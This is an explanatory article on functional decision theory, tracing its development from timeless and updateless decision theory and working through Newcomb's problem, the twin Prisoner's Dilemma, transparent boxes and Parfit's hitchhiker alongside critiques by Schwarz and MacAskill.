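# Functional Decision Theory: Yudkowsky and Soares's Rule for Choosing, Blackmail, and the Unexplained Logical Counterfactual

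## What a decision theory is for, and where functional decision theory came from

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out in 2017. It competes with two older theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The three give the same advice about most everyday choices, but they differ when somebody has predicted what the agent will choose or is reasoning just as she does. Philosophers therefore argue about FDT mainly through small invented cases of that sort, involving money in boxes or letters from blackmailers. To apply FDT, an agent must work out what else would have been different if her own reasoning had reached another conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this leaves a large gap in the theory, because nobody yet has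 a general method for doing so.

A decision theory is a rule for working out which act an agent ought to take, given the acts open to her, her beliefs, and how much she wants each possible outcome. All three theories begin with expected utility. An outcome's utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants it. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and the agent should take the act with the highest expected utility.

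In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) gives the example of someone who values chocolate ice cream at 10, vanilla at 5 and no ice cream at 0. If she can have either a 10% chance of chocolate or a 30% chance of vanilla, she should choose the vanilla, since 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and 0.1 × 10 = 1. If she can have either a 50% chance of chocolate or a 90% chance of vanilla, she should choose the chocolate, since 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, although she is then much more likely to get nothing. Yudkowsky grants that real people often choose otherwise, but the theory concerns what a rational agent should do.

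### Good news and good effects

In the ice-cream example, the probabilities are given in the offer. Usually the agent has to work them out herself, one set for each act, and EDT and CDT differ on how she should do this.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent asks how probable each outcome is given that she performs the act. The best act is the one she would be happiest to learn she had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she asks how probable each outcome would be if she were to perform the act, counting only what the act would cause.

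CDT therefore needs counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if something were different. These can differ sharply from what one would infer from evidence. A driver braking hard on a forest road is evidence that a deer was standing there. But if she had not braked, the deer would still have been there.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a case in 1978, which Yudkowsky retells, where this matters for a choice. King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that kings without charisma often do such things and often lose their thrones, while charismatic kings rarely do either. He also knows that the affairs do not cause the revolts. What causes them is a sneaky and ignoble bearing, which a king has or lacks whatever he does about the woman. If Solomon follows EDT, he notices that sending for her would be bad news about his bearing, and so about his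 throne, and he holds back. If he follows CDT, he reasons that his bearing is already fixed and that the revolt is no likelier if he sends for her, so he sends. (Some evidential theorists reply that a king who knows his own desires has had the bad news already, so that the act adds none.)

If the affairs did cause the revolts, both theories would count the revolt equally against the act. EDT and CDT can disagree only when something the agent cares about correlates with her act without being an effect of it. Solomon's bearing is one example. Another is a forecast of the agent's choice, which a forecaster makes before the choice and can still get right nearly every time. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has already filled a box with money or left it empty, depending on what she expects the agent to do. Yudkowsky traces the split between the two schools to the dispute over this problem.

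Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that EDT lets spurious correlations affect the decision, while CDT ignores some correlations that should count. FDT therefore depends on telling the two kinds apart, and it is not obvious that it can do so in every case.

### Graphs and interventions

The method of computing counterfactuals that FDT borrows comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Yudkowsky explains it with a slippery pavement, and three of his variables are enough here. Rain makes the pavement wet, and wetness makes it slippery:

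rain → wet → slippery

The graph shows only what affects what, so the probabilities have to come from elsewhere. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, the pavement is wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days, and a wet pavement is slippery 80% of the time.

A woman sees from her window that the pavement is wet. Out of 100 days, the pavement is wet on 18 days with rain and 8 days without, so her probability of rain should rise from 20% to 18/26, or about 69%. Her neighbour pours a bucket of water over the pavement. He also knows that it is wet, but he has learned nothing about the weather, so his probability of rain should stay at 20%. Both should assign an 80% probability to the pavement being slippery.

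The neighbour's action is an intervention. To compute its effects, we cut every arrow leading into the variable, set the variable to the chosen value, and recompute only what lies downstream. Pearl writes this as do(...), here do(wet). Programmers may find it easier to picture the graph as a short program in which each line computes one variable from earlier ones and some randomness. An intervention replaces one of those lines with a line that sets the variable to a constant.

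An agent who follows EDT treats her own act as something she has observed, like the wet pavement the woman sees from her window, while an agent who follows CDT treats it as an intervention, like the neighbour's bucket.

Philosophers and statisticians still work in these terms. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines EDT and CDT with causal models of this kind to compare them on equal footing. He then proposes his own rule, under which agents maximize a subjective model of their own counterfactual utility. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT's answers throughout. So the dispute that FDT entered is still open.

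An agent who applies the surgery to herself cuts the arrows leading to her act, so the act has no causes in her model while she deliberates. The Alignment Forum's *Updateless Decision Theory* likens this to dualist theories of free will, on which choices come from outside the physical world. The fiction is usually harmless, but it may do harm when another part of the world contains a copy of the agent's reasoning.

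### The twin, and two calculators

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) illustrate the difficulty using a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical deterministic agents who cannot communicate. Each agent gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. Neither choice causes the other, so under CDT p stays the same whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of p, so two agents who follow CDT end up with 1 each. But because the agents are identical, they can only get 2 each or 1 each, never 3 and 0.

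Soares and Fallenstein add that the copy need not be perfect. If the other agent makes the same choice 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 1.8 on average and defecting 1.2. Many causal decision theorists still accept the argument for defecting. An agent who follows EDT cooperates because her cooperating is good news about what the other agent will do, but she would also act on the bad news in Solomon's case. FDT's developers wanted a theory that recommends cooperating with the twin but lets Solomon ignore the bad news.

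Parts of the idea are older. Soares and Levinstein list the philosopher David Gauthier (1994) among those who had proposed something related. Gauthier is best known for arguing that it can be rational to keep an agreement even when one would gain by breaking it. Gary Drescher came closer in *Good and Real* (2006), where he defends cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. He argues that if defecting is the right choice for one player, it is also the right choice for the other. A player's choice to cooperate can therefore entail that the other player cooperates, even though it cannot cause the other to do so.

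Yudkowsky had been referring for some time to an unpublished "timeless decision theory" on LessWrong, a discussion site he had founded. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, did not expect it to appear soon and wrote up an alternative, which the online *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Dai describes the agent as an algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. He proposes that it should consider every place in the world where the algorithm runs on that input, or where something logically equivalent to it runs, and choose the output with the best overall result.

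Dai's algorithm also never discards the possibilities that its observations rule out. He tests this on counterfactual mugging, a case that Vladimir Nesov introduced that March. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, an agent that would pay ends up with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while an agent that would refuse keeps $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, paying looks like a loss to an agent that updates on what it has seen, but Dai's algorithm still pays because it continues to count the tails outcome.

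The name "updateless decision theory" came after the post. The theory's contribution was to have the agent choose the policy that is best when judged across all the ways the world might have gone. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation she might make.

Dai's post prompted Yudkowsky to publish a summary that same month, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and the long paper followed in 2010. The summary describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Suppose someone knows the exact physical state of each but has not done the multiplication. By the usual rules for causal graphs, her remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of her uncertainty about the other, since she already knows all of their causes. But if she hears that the display on Mars reads 56,088, she will conclude that the one on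 Venus does too. Yudkowsky infers that the graph is missing a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

He then replaces the calculators with the agent's own reasoning. Timeless decision theory's contribution was to treat a choice as the output of an abstract computation, so that the agent intervenes on the output of every copy of that computation at once. The twin's choice therefore changes with the agent's, while Solomon's bearing stays the same because it involves no copy of the computation that produces his decision.

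The gap in FDT was already present in its immediate predecessors, and both Dai and Yudkowsky saw it. Dai simply assumed that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for judging what follows from each possible output. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not yet say in general how to draw a graph containing computations that depend on other computations or reason about them without running them step by step.

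### Publication

Soares and Fallenstein, at MIRI, took up the problem because they wanted to know what a good decision is before anyone builds a machine that makes important ones. They singled out policy selection and logical counterfactuals (what would be true if some logical truth were false) as the two promising recent ideas. They were also blunter than their predecessors about the difficulty. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so comparing its options requires describing a world in which it does something it does not do. They wrote that there was no satisfactory theory of how to describe such a world.

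FDT grew out of this work. Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein call it a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. According to *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares drafted that paper before *Cheating Death in Damascus*, and it was once much longer. Material cut from the early drafts became the second paper, which Soares and Levinstein presented at a workshop in Seattle in May 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares released *Functional Decision Theory* as a preprint that October and revised it in May 2018.

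Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and published parts of his report in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended heavy revision and resubmission, but the paper had already been revised once and the editors rejected it, which he found understandable. Schwarz thinks the theory is wrong, but he says this was not his reason for the recommendation, since arguments in published papers rarely convince him either. He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short in its clarity, its handling of the existing literature and the coherence of its arguments.

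The companion paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), was published in the *Journal of Philosophy*, so FDT does have a peer-reviewed statement. That is some evidence that philosophers take the theory seriously, but not that its main difficulty has been resolved. The paper's 2017 version left logical counterfactuals to future work, on the ground that FDT's verdicts were clear enough in the cases discussed. Its abstract ended with a warning that a full specification of FDT would need a theory of logical counterfactuals. The journal abstract omits this warning.

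An agent's decision function is the mathematical function that her reasoning computes, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. The same function may be in use in other places and at other times, as *When to take one box, when to take two* stresses in its paraphrase of FDT. Under FDT, she should choose the output of her decision function that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

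## Newcomb's problem: the definition and the calculation

Newcomb's problem is the simplest case in which FDT's rule leads to a different choice than CDT's. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had formulated it. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares use the following figures.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in similar cases has put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A. The predictor has since left, and the contents of box B are now fixed. The dollars stand for utilities, so an extra $1,000 is worth the same to a millionaire as to anyone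 else.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly between the two choices. Philosophers still disagree. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of professional philosophers chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

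### Three formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares compare three agents named Eve, Carl and Fiona, who follow EDT, CDT and FDT respectively. All three maximize expected utility. They differ only in how they construct the hypothetical scenarios they use to assign probabilities to each act's outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares liken these scenarios to notes on scratch paper. An agent writes one for each act, reads off a value and throws the notes away, without having to believe any of them.

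Eve's formula is

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

P is Eve's probability distribution, or her degrees of belief. OBS is the variable for what she observes, and x is what she has actually observed. ACT is the variable for what she physically does, and a is one of the acts open to her. V is the utility of the outcome. E(V | ...) is the average of V, weighted by her probabilities given what is to the right of the bar, and argmaxₐ selects the act a with the highest average. For each act, Eve supposes she has learned that she does it and asks how well off she should then expect to be.

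Carl's formula is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Its two new parts are the causal graph G and Pearl's intervention do(ACT = a), in which Carl sets the variable for his own act.

Fiona's formula is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

G is a dependency graph, with nodes for the outputs of mathematical functions as well as for physical events. Yudkowsky and Soares take it as given, although they have no general method for drawing one. The expression in quotation marks (underlined instead in the original) names a variable, the output of Fiona's decision function when its inputs are her own beliefs, graph and observations.

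Carl intervenes on the node for a physical fact, what his body does, while Fiona intervenes on the node for a logical fact, what her decision function outputs, which then determines her act and everything else downstream. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the same contrast. Under both theories the agent's intervention separates her act from the state of the problem, but under FDT the act still depends on a function that takes the whole structure of the problem as input.

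The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x, which matters once the agent can see into box B. In the ordinary problem she sees nothing relevant to the choice, so x can be omitted from all three.

### A function that refers to itself

Fiona's formula has FDT on both sides, which looks circular. If she needed the output of her decision function to work out that same output, she could never start.

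Fiona does not need to know what the function actually outputs, because she can reason about a variable without knowing its value. Someone who writes s = 6288 + 1048 can likewise see that s must be even before adding the numbers. Fiona sets her variable to "one-box" and then to "two-box", notes the result each time, and returns whichever did better.

There is also a worry about size. The graph contains a node whose name refers to the graph, so a full description of the graph seems to need a full description of the graph inside it, and so on without end. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, which shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. Programmers call the technique quining, and it works in English too:

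> Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the whole instruction. It avoids infinite nesting because it contains only one half of itself and a recipe for producing the other half. Fiona's graph can refer to itself in the same way.

### The three calculations

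Eve starts with one-boxing. If she learned that she had taken only box B, she would be 99% sure that it was full:

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

If she learned that she had taken both boxes, she would be only 1% sure that box B was full:

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So Eve takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares print her expected payoff from doing so as $999,000, apparently by mistake, though the error does not affect her choice. The figure should be $990,000, because they state the 99% probability in the same sentence and value an empty box B on its own at $0. They also print $990,000 for Fiona, whose arithmetic is identical. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) likewise gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two with a predictor of this accuracy.

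Eve's calculation assumes that she gives both acts a nonzero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares have her ignore any act to which she assigns probability zero, so if she were already certain that she would two-box, she would two-box for lack of an alternative. They count this against EDT because her choice would then depend on what she expected herself to do. In response, Schwarz points out that many theorists allow probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero, and he sees no reason to prefer an act of known value to one of undefined value.

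In Carl's graph, a predisposition that he already has leads both to his act and to the prediction, and the prediction leads to the contents of box B:

act ← predisposition → prediction → box B

When he intervenes on his act, he cuts the arrow that leads into it. Box B does not lie downstream of the act, so the probability that it is full stays the same whatever he does. Call this probability p. One-boxing is then worth

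p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

and two-boxing is worth

p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more for every value of p, so Carl takes both boxes. He knows the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so he should expect box B to be empty.

Fiona's graph has the output of her decision function where Carl's has the predisposition:

act ← output of decision function → prediction → box B

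She intervenes on that output. If she sets it to "one-box", she one-boxes and the probability that box B is full becomes 99%. If she sets it to "two-box", she two-boxes and the probability becomes 1%. Her expected values are therefore $990,000 and $11,000, the same as Eve's, so she takes one box.

If Carl is 99% sure that the predictor foresaw his two-boxing, then p is 0.01, and he values two-boxing at $11,000 and one-boxing at $10,000. Fiona also values two-boxing at $11,000. They disagree only about how much a two-boxer would have had if he had taken one box, and Fiona's figure is $980,000 higher than Carl's.

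Fiona should one-box even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, rather than 99%. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever choice Fiona makes, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000r to her and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r. One-boxing is therefore better whenever r exceeds 0.5005.

Once Fiona has worked this out, she is almost certain that she will take one box, and so about 99% certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she would misuse this belief if she took box A as well, because the belief rests on her decision function's real output, "one-box". To evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that the function outputs "two-box", and in that scenario box B is probably empty. She thinks it makes no sense to vary her conclusion while holding fixed a competent forecast of it, but she does not believe that her choice sends any signal back in time.

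### Two calculators

Fiona's answer depends on the arrow from her decision function to the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares explain this arrow with two calculators, much like those on Mars and Venus in Yudkowsky's 2009 post.

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are each adding 6288 and 1048. They may differ in design, but both will display 7336 unless one malfunctions. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function.

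Any two calculators on Earth share some history, so their displays might agree only because of a common cause. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore imagine the same pair on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens have discovered arithmetic independently. The displays would still agree, and we would hardly call the link between them causal. Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what a mathematical function is, or whether such things exist.

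Two further examples clarify what counts as subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator displays. If it had displayed something else, she would have written something else, so her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore count causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In the second example, the scribe's calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours match only by coincidence, and Fiona ignores such matches.

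The predictor is supposed to be like the second calculator. She bases her prediction on a representation of the agent, which might be a mental model, some notes or a computer simulation. To the extent that she makes no errors, her prediction has to match the agent's act. Soares and Levinstein relax the requirement further. In their version of Death in Damascus, Death may know nothing about how a traveller reasons and look up his destination in an appointment book. If the book is reliable, they say, its entries still depend on the traveller's decision function. They also admit that, when a predictor runs only an approximation of the agent, nobody can yet say in general whether the two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together.

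In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill attacks the notion of "the same function". He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign where ours would show none, and none where ours would show one. Given 6288 + 1048, it displays −7336. It may be computing the negative of the sum, or it may be computing the sum, as ours do, in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks that no further fact settles which, because the two calculators are only physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to read its display. If he is right, no fact settles whether the predictor ran Fiona's decision function either, and FDT has no definite answer even in Newcomb's problem.

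The example is less damaging than MacAskill suggests, because on either reading both displays would have been different if 6288 + 1048 had equaled something else. Fiona can therefore keep an arrow from the sum to each display without deciding whether the two machines compute the same function. But then she can't explain the arrows by saying that the machines compute the same function, and she needs another account of when one process depends on the output of a function that another computes. MacAskill anticipates this reply and expects the same problem to return, because most accounts of physical computation allow a single process to run very many algorithms at once. On some mapping, even part of the US economy might be running Fiona's algorithm.

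### Type and token

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe the difference between Carl and Fiona using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. The word "box" is a type, and each printed occurrence of it is a token. Carl intervenes on a token, the act his body performs on this occasion. Fiona intervenes on the type, which covers every place where something computes her decision function on the same inputs.

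The philosopher Leslie (1991) had come close to this idea. He imagined a universe in two halves, with an exact double of himself in the other half. If he throws a stone and kills a bird, his double does too, and Leslie said that he "quasi-causes" the second bird's death. He did not count this as true causation, but he thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. On that view, an agent deciding what to do has every reason to take her double's act into account.

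The twin version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure. Yudkowsky and Soares use different payoffs for it than Soares and Fallenstein did. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defecting | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

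The four amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with a cooperating twin in place of a full box. The philosopher David Lewis had already argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. He called defecting "ratting" because he considered it rational.

Carl's calculation is the same as before, so he defects. In Fiona's graph, a single node for the output of the decision function has arrows to both her act and her twin's. If she sets the node to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000. So she cooperates, even if she doesn't care about her twin.

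The arrow is easier to defend here than in Newcomb's problem because the twin computes the function herself, so we don't have to ask whether a predictor's notes represent it.

### Dominance

The standard argument for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing. One act dominates another if it turns out better in every possible state of the world, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column of the Newcomb table. This argument does not need Carl's p. Most people who take both boxes give some version of it.

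Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. He mistakenly treats the result as settled, although studying would make passing more likely. The dominance argument works only if the states are independent of the acts, which for a causal decision theorist means causally independent. The contents of box B meet this condition, but the exam result does not.

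The argument also holds if the predictor is certain to be right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An agent who takes one box and gets $1,000,000 would still have been $1,000 better off if she had taken both, although some people think that the choice is then simply between $1,000,000 and $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that "would have been" is the point at issue. Whether one act dominates another depends on what we hold fixed when we compare them. Carl finds two-boxing better because he holds fixed everything that his act does not cause. Fiona holds fixed how predictions depend on her decision function, so switching from one box to two makes her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares also define a matching notion of dominance for EDT, in terms of conditional expectations. On their account, every theory of counterfactuals has its own notion of dominance, so a causalist who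 appeals to dominance is only restating CDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that Carl's way of holding things fixed is defective, because when he imagines switching to one box while the prediction stays the same, he imagines his body doing one thing while his decision function outputs another. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336.

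Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists hold the decision function fixed. On his account, a causal decision theorist who considers what would happen if she took one box imagines that her decision function outputs "one-box" and that she acts on it. She holds the contents of box B fixed because nothing she does can affect them. Schwarz seems to be right. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the agent could take one box and find it empty without any calculator malfunctioning. Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case when the predictor is infallible. Carl, who leaves with $1,000, will say that he would have left with nothing if he had taken one box, but that could happen only if the infallible predictor had been wrong.

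Their point about dominance stands even if the calculator comparison fails, but it only removes an argument for two-boxing and doesn't give one for one-boxing. Fiona's notion of dominance is no more neutral than Carl's. Causal decision theorists also have arguments for two-boxing that do not mention dominance. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, says that two-boxers see no choice between taking the million and leaving it, since either it is already there for them or it is not. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, give counterexamples to the causal dominance principle and conclude that it is false. They still recommend taking both boxes, based on a different principle that ties rational choice to guidance and to maximizing actual value.

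### Two meanings of "if"

In his referee report, Schwarz complained that for much of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares write as though two different questions were the same: what would happen if the agent took one box, and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box.

The two questions are easy to confuse, because in Newcomb's problem Fiona takes one box exactly when her decision function outputs "one-box". But the answers can differ. Schwarz asks us to suppose that box B is empty. By the ordinary rules of English, if you took just that box, you would get an empty box. To say that you would find a million in it is a surprising claim about what an English sentence means, and evidence that one-boxers get rich in the long run does not support it. Schwarz allows that with a highly reliable predictor the sentence can be read a second way, as the philosopher Terry Horgan had pointed out.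 On this reading, one reasons backwards from the act to the prediction that must have preceded it, and "you would get a million" is true. But the ordinary reading remains available, and it becomes the more natural one as the predictor gets less reliable.

Schwarz adds that FDT would be a kind of CDT if Yudkowsky and Soares did mean the question about the act. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker had proposed that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probability of conditionals of the form "if I did this, that would be so". Gibbard and Harper built their version of CDT on his proposal. An agent who applied this rule and believed that she would find a million if she took one box would one-box. She would differ from other causal decision theorists only over which conditionals are true.

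The paper first treats the question about the act and the question about the decision function as one in its general definition of expected utility. The definition uses the probability of an outcome in a scenario where the agent executes an act, and Yudkowsky and Soares present EDT, CDT and FDT as different ways of specifying that scenario. Their account of Fiona also treats the two questions as one. If someone asks her what would happen if she two-boxed, she replies that her decision function would first have to output "two-box", and then answers the question about the function.

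FDT's formula specifies the intervention as do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a), so Fiona supposes that her decision function outputs a and then recomputes other variables, including ACT. This is the second of Schwarz's questions, but the variable stands for the function's output on Fiona's own inputs, so supposing its value does not settle what FDT would recommend to someone with other beliefs or goals.

Soares and Levinstein are more explicit in their companion paper. They use "MyAlgorithm(input) = a" as the antecedent of the conditionals that the agent must assess, and they summarize the theory as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes the theory's predecessor similarly, with a logical proposition about the algorithm's output that affects both the prediction and the decision. MacAskill also notes that, strictly speaking, FDT assesses the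 outputs of algorithms and not acts.

Schwarz recommended that Yudkowsky and Soares drop their claims about what would happen if the agent performed the act, and evaluate an act only by supposing that FDT outputs it in the problem at hand. The formula already does this, so Fiona loses nothing by accepting the change. She can then agree with Schwarz that if she took both boxes, box B would still contain whatever it contains, and she would be $1,000 richer than if she had left box A behind. But she does not choose by that comparison. She still needs a reason to judge her acts by a supposition about her decision function, and the main reason Yudkowsky and Soares offer is that agents who do so end up with more money.

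## Two transparent boxes and the hitchhiker: acting against what one sees

In Newcomb's problem, Fiona chooses without knowing what is in box B. In a variant proposed by Drescher, both boxes are transparent. Box A holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she expected Fiona to leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. Fiona sees that both are full. She can take only the $1,000,000, or she can take the $1,000 as well.

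Yudkowsky and Soares write that most people think she should take both boxes, but under FDT she should leave the $1,000. They defend this advice by comparing the case with one the philosopher Derek Parfit invented, where many people's intuitions match FDT's answer.

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. The agent is now safely in the city, next to a cash machine. Should she pay the driver?

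| | Transparent boxes | Hitchhiker |
|---|---|---|
| What the other person forecasts | Leaving $1,000 on seeing both boxes full | Paying $1,000 on reaching the city |
| What she does if she expects it | Fills box B | Gives the agent a ride |
| What the agent knows when she chooses | Box B is full | She is in the city |
| What she can still gain | The $1,000 in box A | The $1,000 she would have paid |

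The payoffs match too. If arriving in the city without paying is worth $0, then paying is worth −$1,000 and dying in the desert −$1,000,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome never changes which act has the higher expected utility, so we can add $1,001,000 to each. Arriving without paying becomes $1,001,000, the payoff for taking both boxes when both are full. Paying becomes $1,000,000, the payoff for taking only box B when it is full. Dying becomes $1,000, the payoff for finding box B empty and taking the $1,000. The one difference is that an agent who finds box B empty can still refuse the $1,000, whereas a hitchhiker left in the desert has nothing more to decide.

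The match also depends on the hitchhiker correctly predicting her own choice. The driver detects lies, so she can tell only what the hitchhiker currently believes she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the hitchhiker is smart enough to get this right. If the hitchhiker sincerely expected to pay and then changed her mind in the city, the driver would have had no lie to detect.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that someone might pay the driver but take both boxes because the money is more vivid in the boxes story and death is more vivid in the hitchhiker's, and because cheating a rescuer seems immoral. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust, but that doesn't favour paying over keeping the money. Someone who is sure that taking both boxes is right could infer that a purely selfish hitchhiker should keep her $1,000, and that the rest of us would pay out of gratitude.

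### Why Carl and Eve take the extra $1,000

Carl and Eve both condition on what they see, which means that they discard every possibility in which box B is empty. Carl's values are then

E(V | do(ACT = two-box), OBS = full) = $1,001,000

E(V | do(ACT = one-box), OBS = full) = $1,000,000

Eve gets the same values by conditioning on ACT = a instead of intervening. When box B was opaque, she left box A behind because doing so was evidence that box B held the million. Now she can see the million, so she learns nothing more about it from her act. In the city, both reason that they are already safe and that paying would only cost them $1,000.

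The predictor can follow this reasoning, so Carl and Eve nearly always find box B empty, and the driver nearly always leaves them in the desert.

One-boxing in the original problem therefore does not commit anyone to EDT. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz recalls an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers were thinking like Eve. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the million was there. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this argument worked just as well with transparent boxes.

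### What Fiona does with the observation

Carl's and Eve's formulas condition on the observation, OBS = x, while Fiona's includes x only in the name of the variable she sets, "FDT(P, G, x)". Her decision function has one output for the input "full" and another for the input "empty", and her graph has a node for each. The prediction determines whether box B is full, which determines what she sees and therefore which node controls her act. When she sees a full box, she sets only the node for "full".

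Fiona trusts her eyes and believes that box B is full, but she does not assume it is full in the scenarios she uses to compare her options. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, she should allow that she might have seen something different if her output had been different.

An agent who never rules anything out can still learn from evidence. Suppose that it rains on 20% of days and Fiona, seeing rain, wonders whether to take an umbrella. Her output for the input "rain" controls only what she does on rainy days. On the other 80% of days she acts on her output for "dry", so those days add the same amount to the value of both options. She therefore takes the umbrella if that is better in the rain, as Carl and Eve would. She departs from them only when the chance of making the observation depends on her output.

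With the boxes it does. Let q be Fiona's probability that she would take both boxes on seeing box B empty. Suppose that her output for "full" is "one-box". With 99% probability the predictor foresees this and fills box B, and Fiona takes the million. With 1% probability the predictor errs and leaves box B empty. Fiona then acts on her output for "empty", which gets her $1,000 with probability q. One-boxing is worth

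0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

Now suppose that her output for "full" is "two-box". There is a 1% chance that the predictor mistakenly fills box B and Fiona takes everything, and a 99% chance that she finds box B empty. Two-boxing is worth

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares print the $10,010 as "$110,00".) Whatever q is, one-boxing is worth at least $979,010 more than two-boxing, so Fiona leaves the $1,000 behind. The correct value of q is 1, because the predictor forecasts only what she does on seeing a full box, and she would gain nothing by refusing the $1,000 when the other box is empty. With q = 1, one-boxing is worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000.

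Just before this calculation, Yudkowsky and Soares display an expression for Fiona to maximize that does include OBS = full. This looks like a slip, because their general formula has no such term and the calculation counts the scenarios in which box B is empty. If Fiona held OBS = full fixed, those scenarios would drop out. One-boxing would then be worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000, so she would take both boxes, like Carl.

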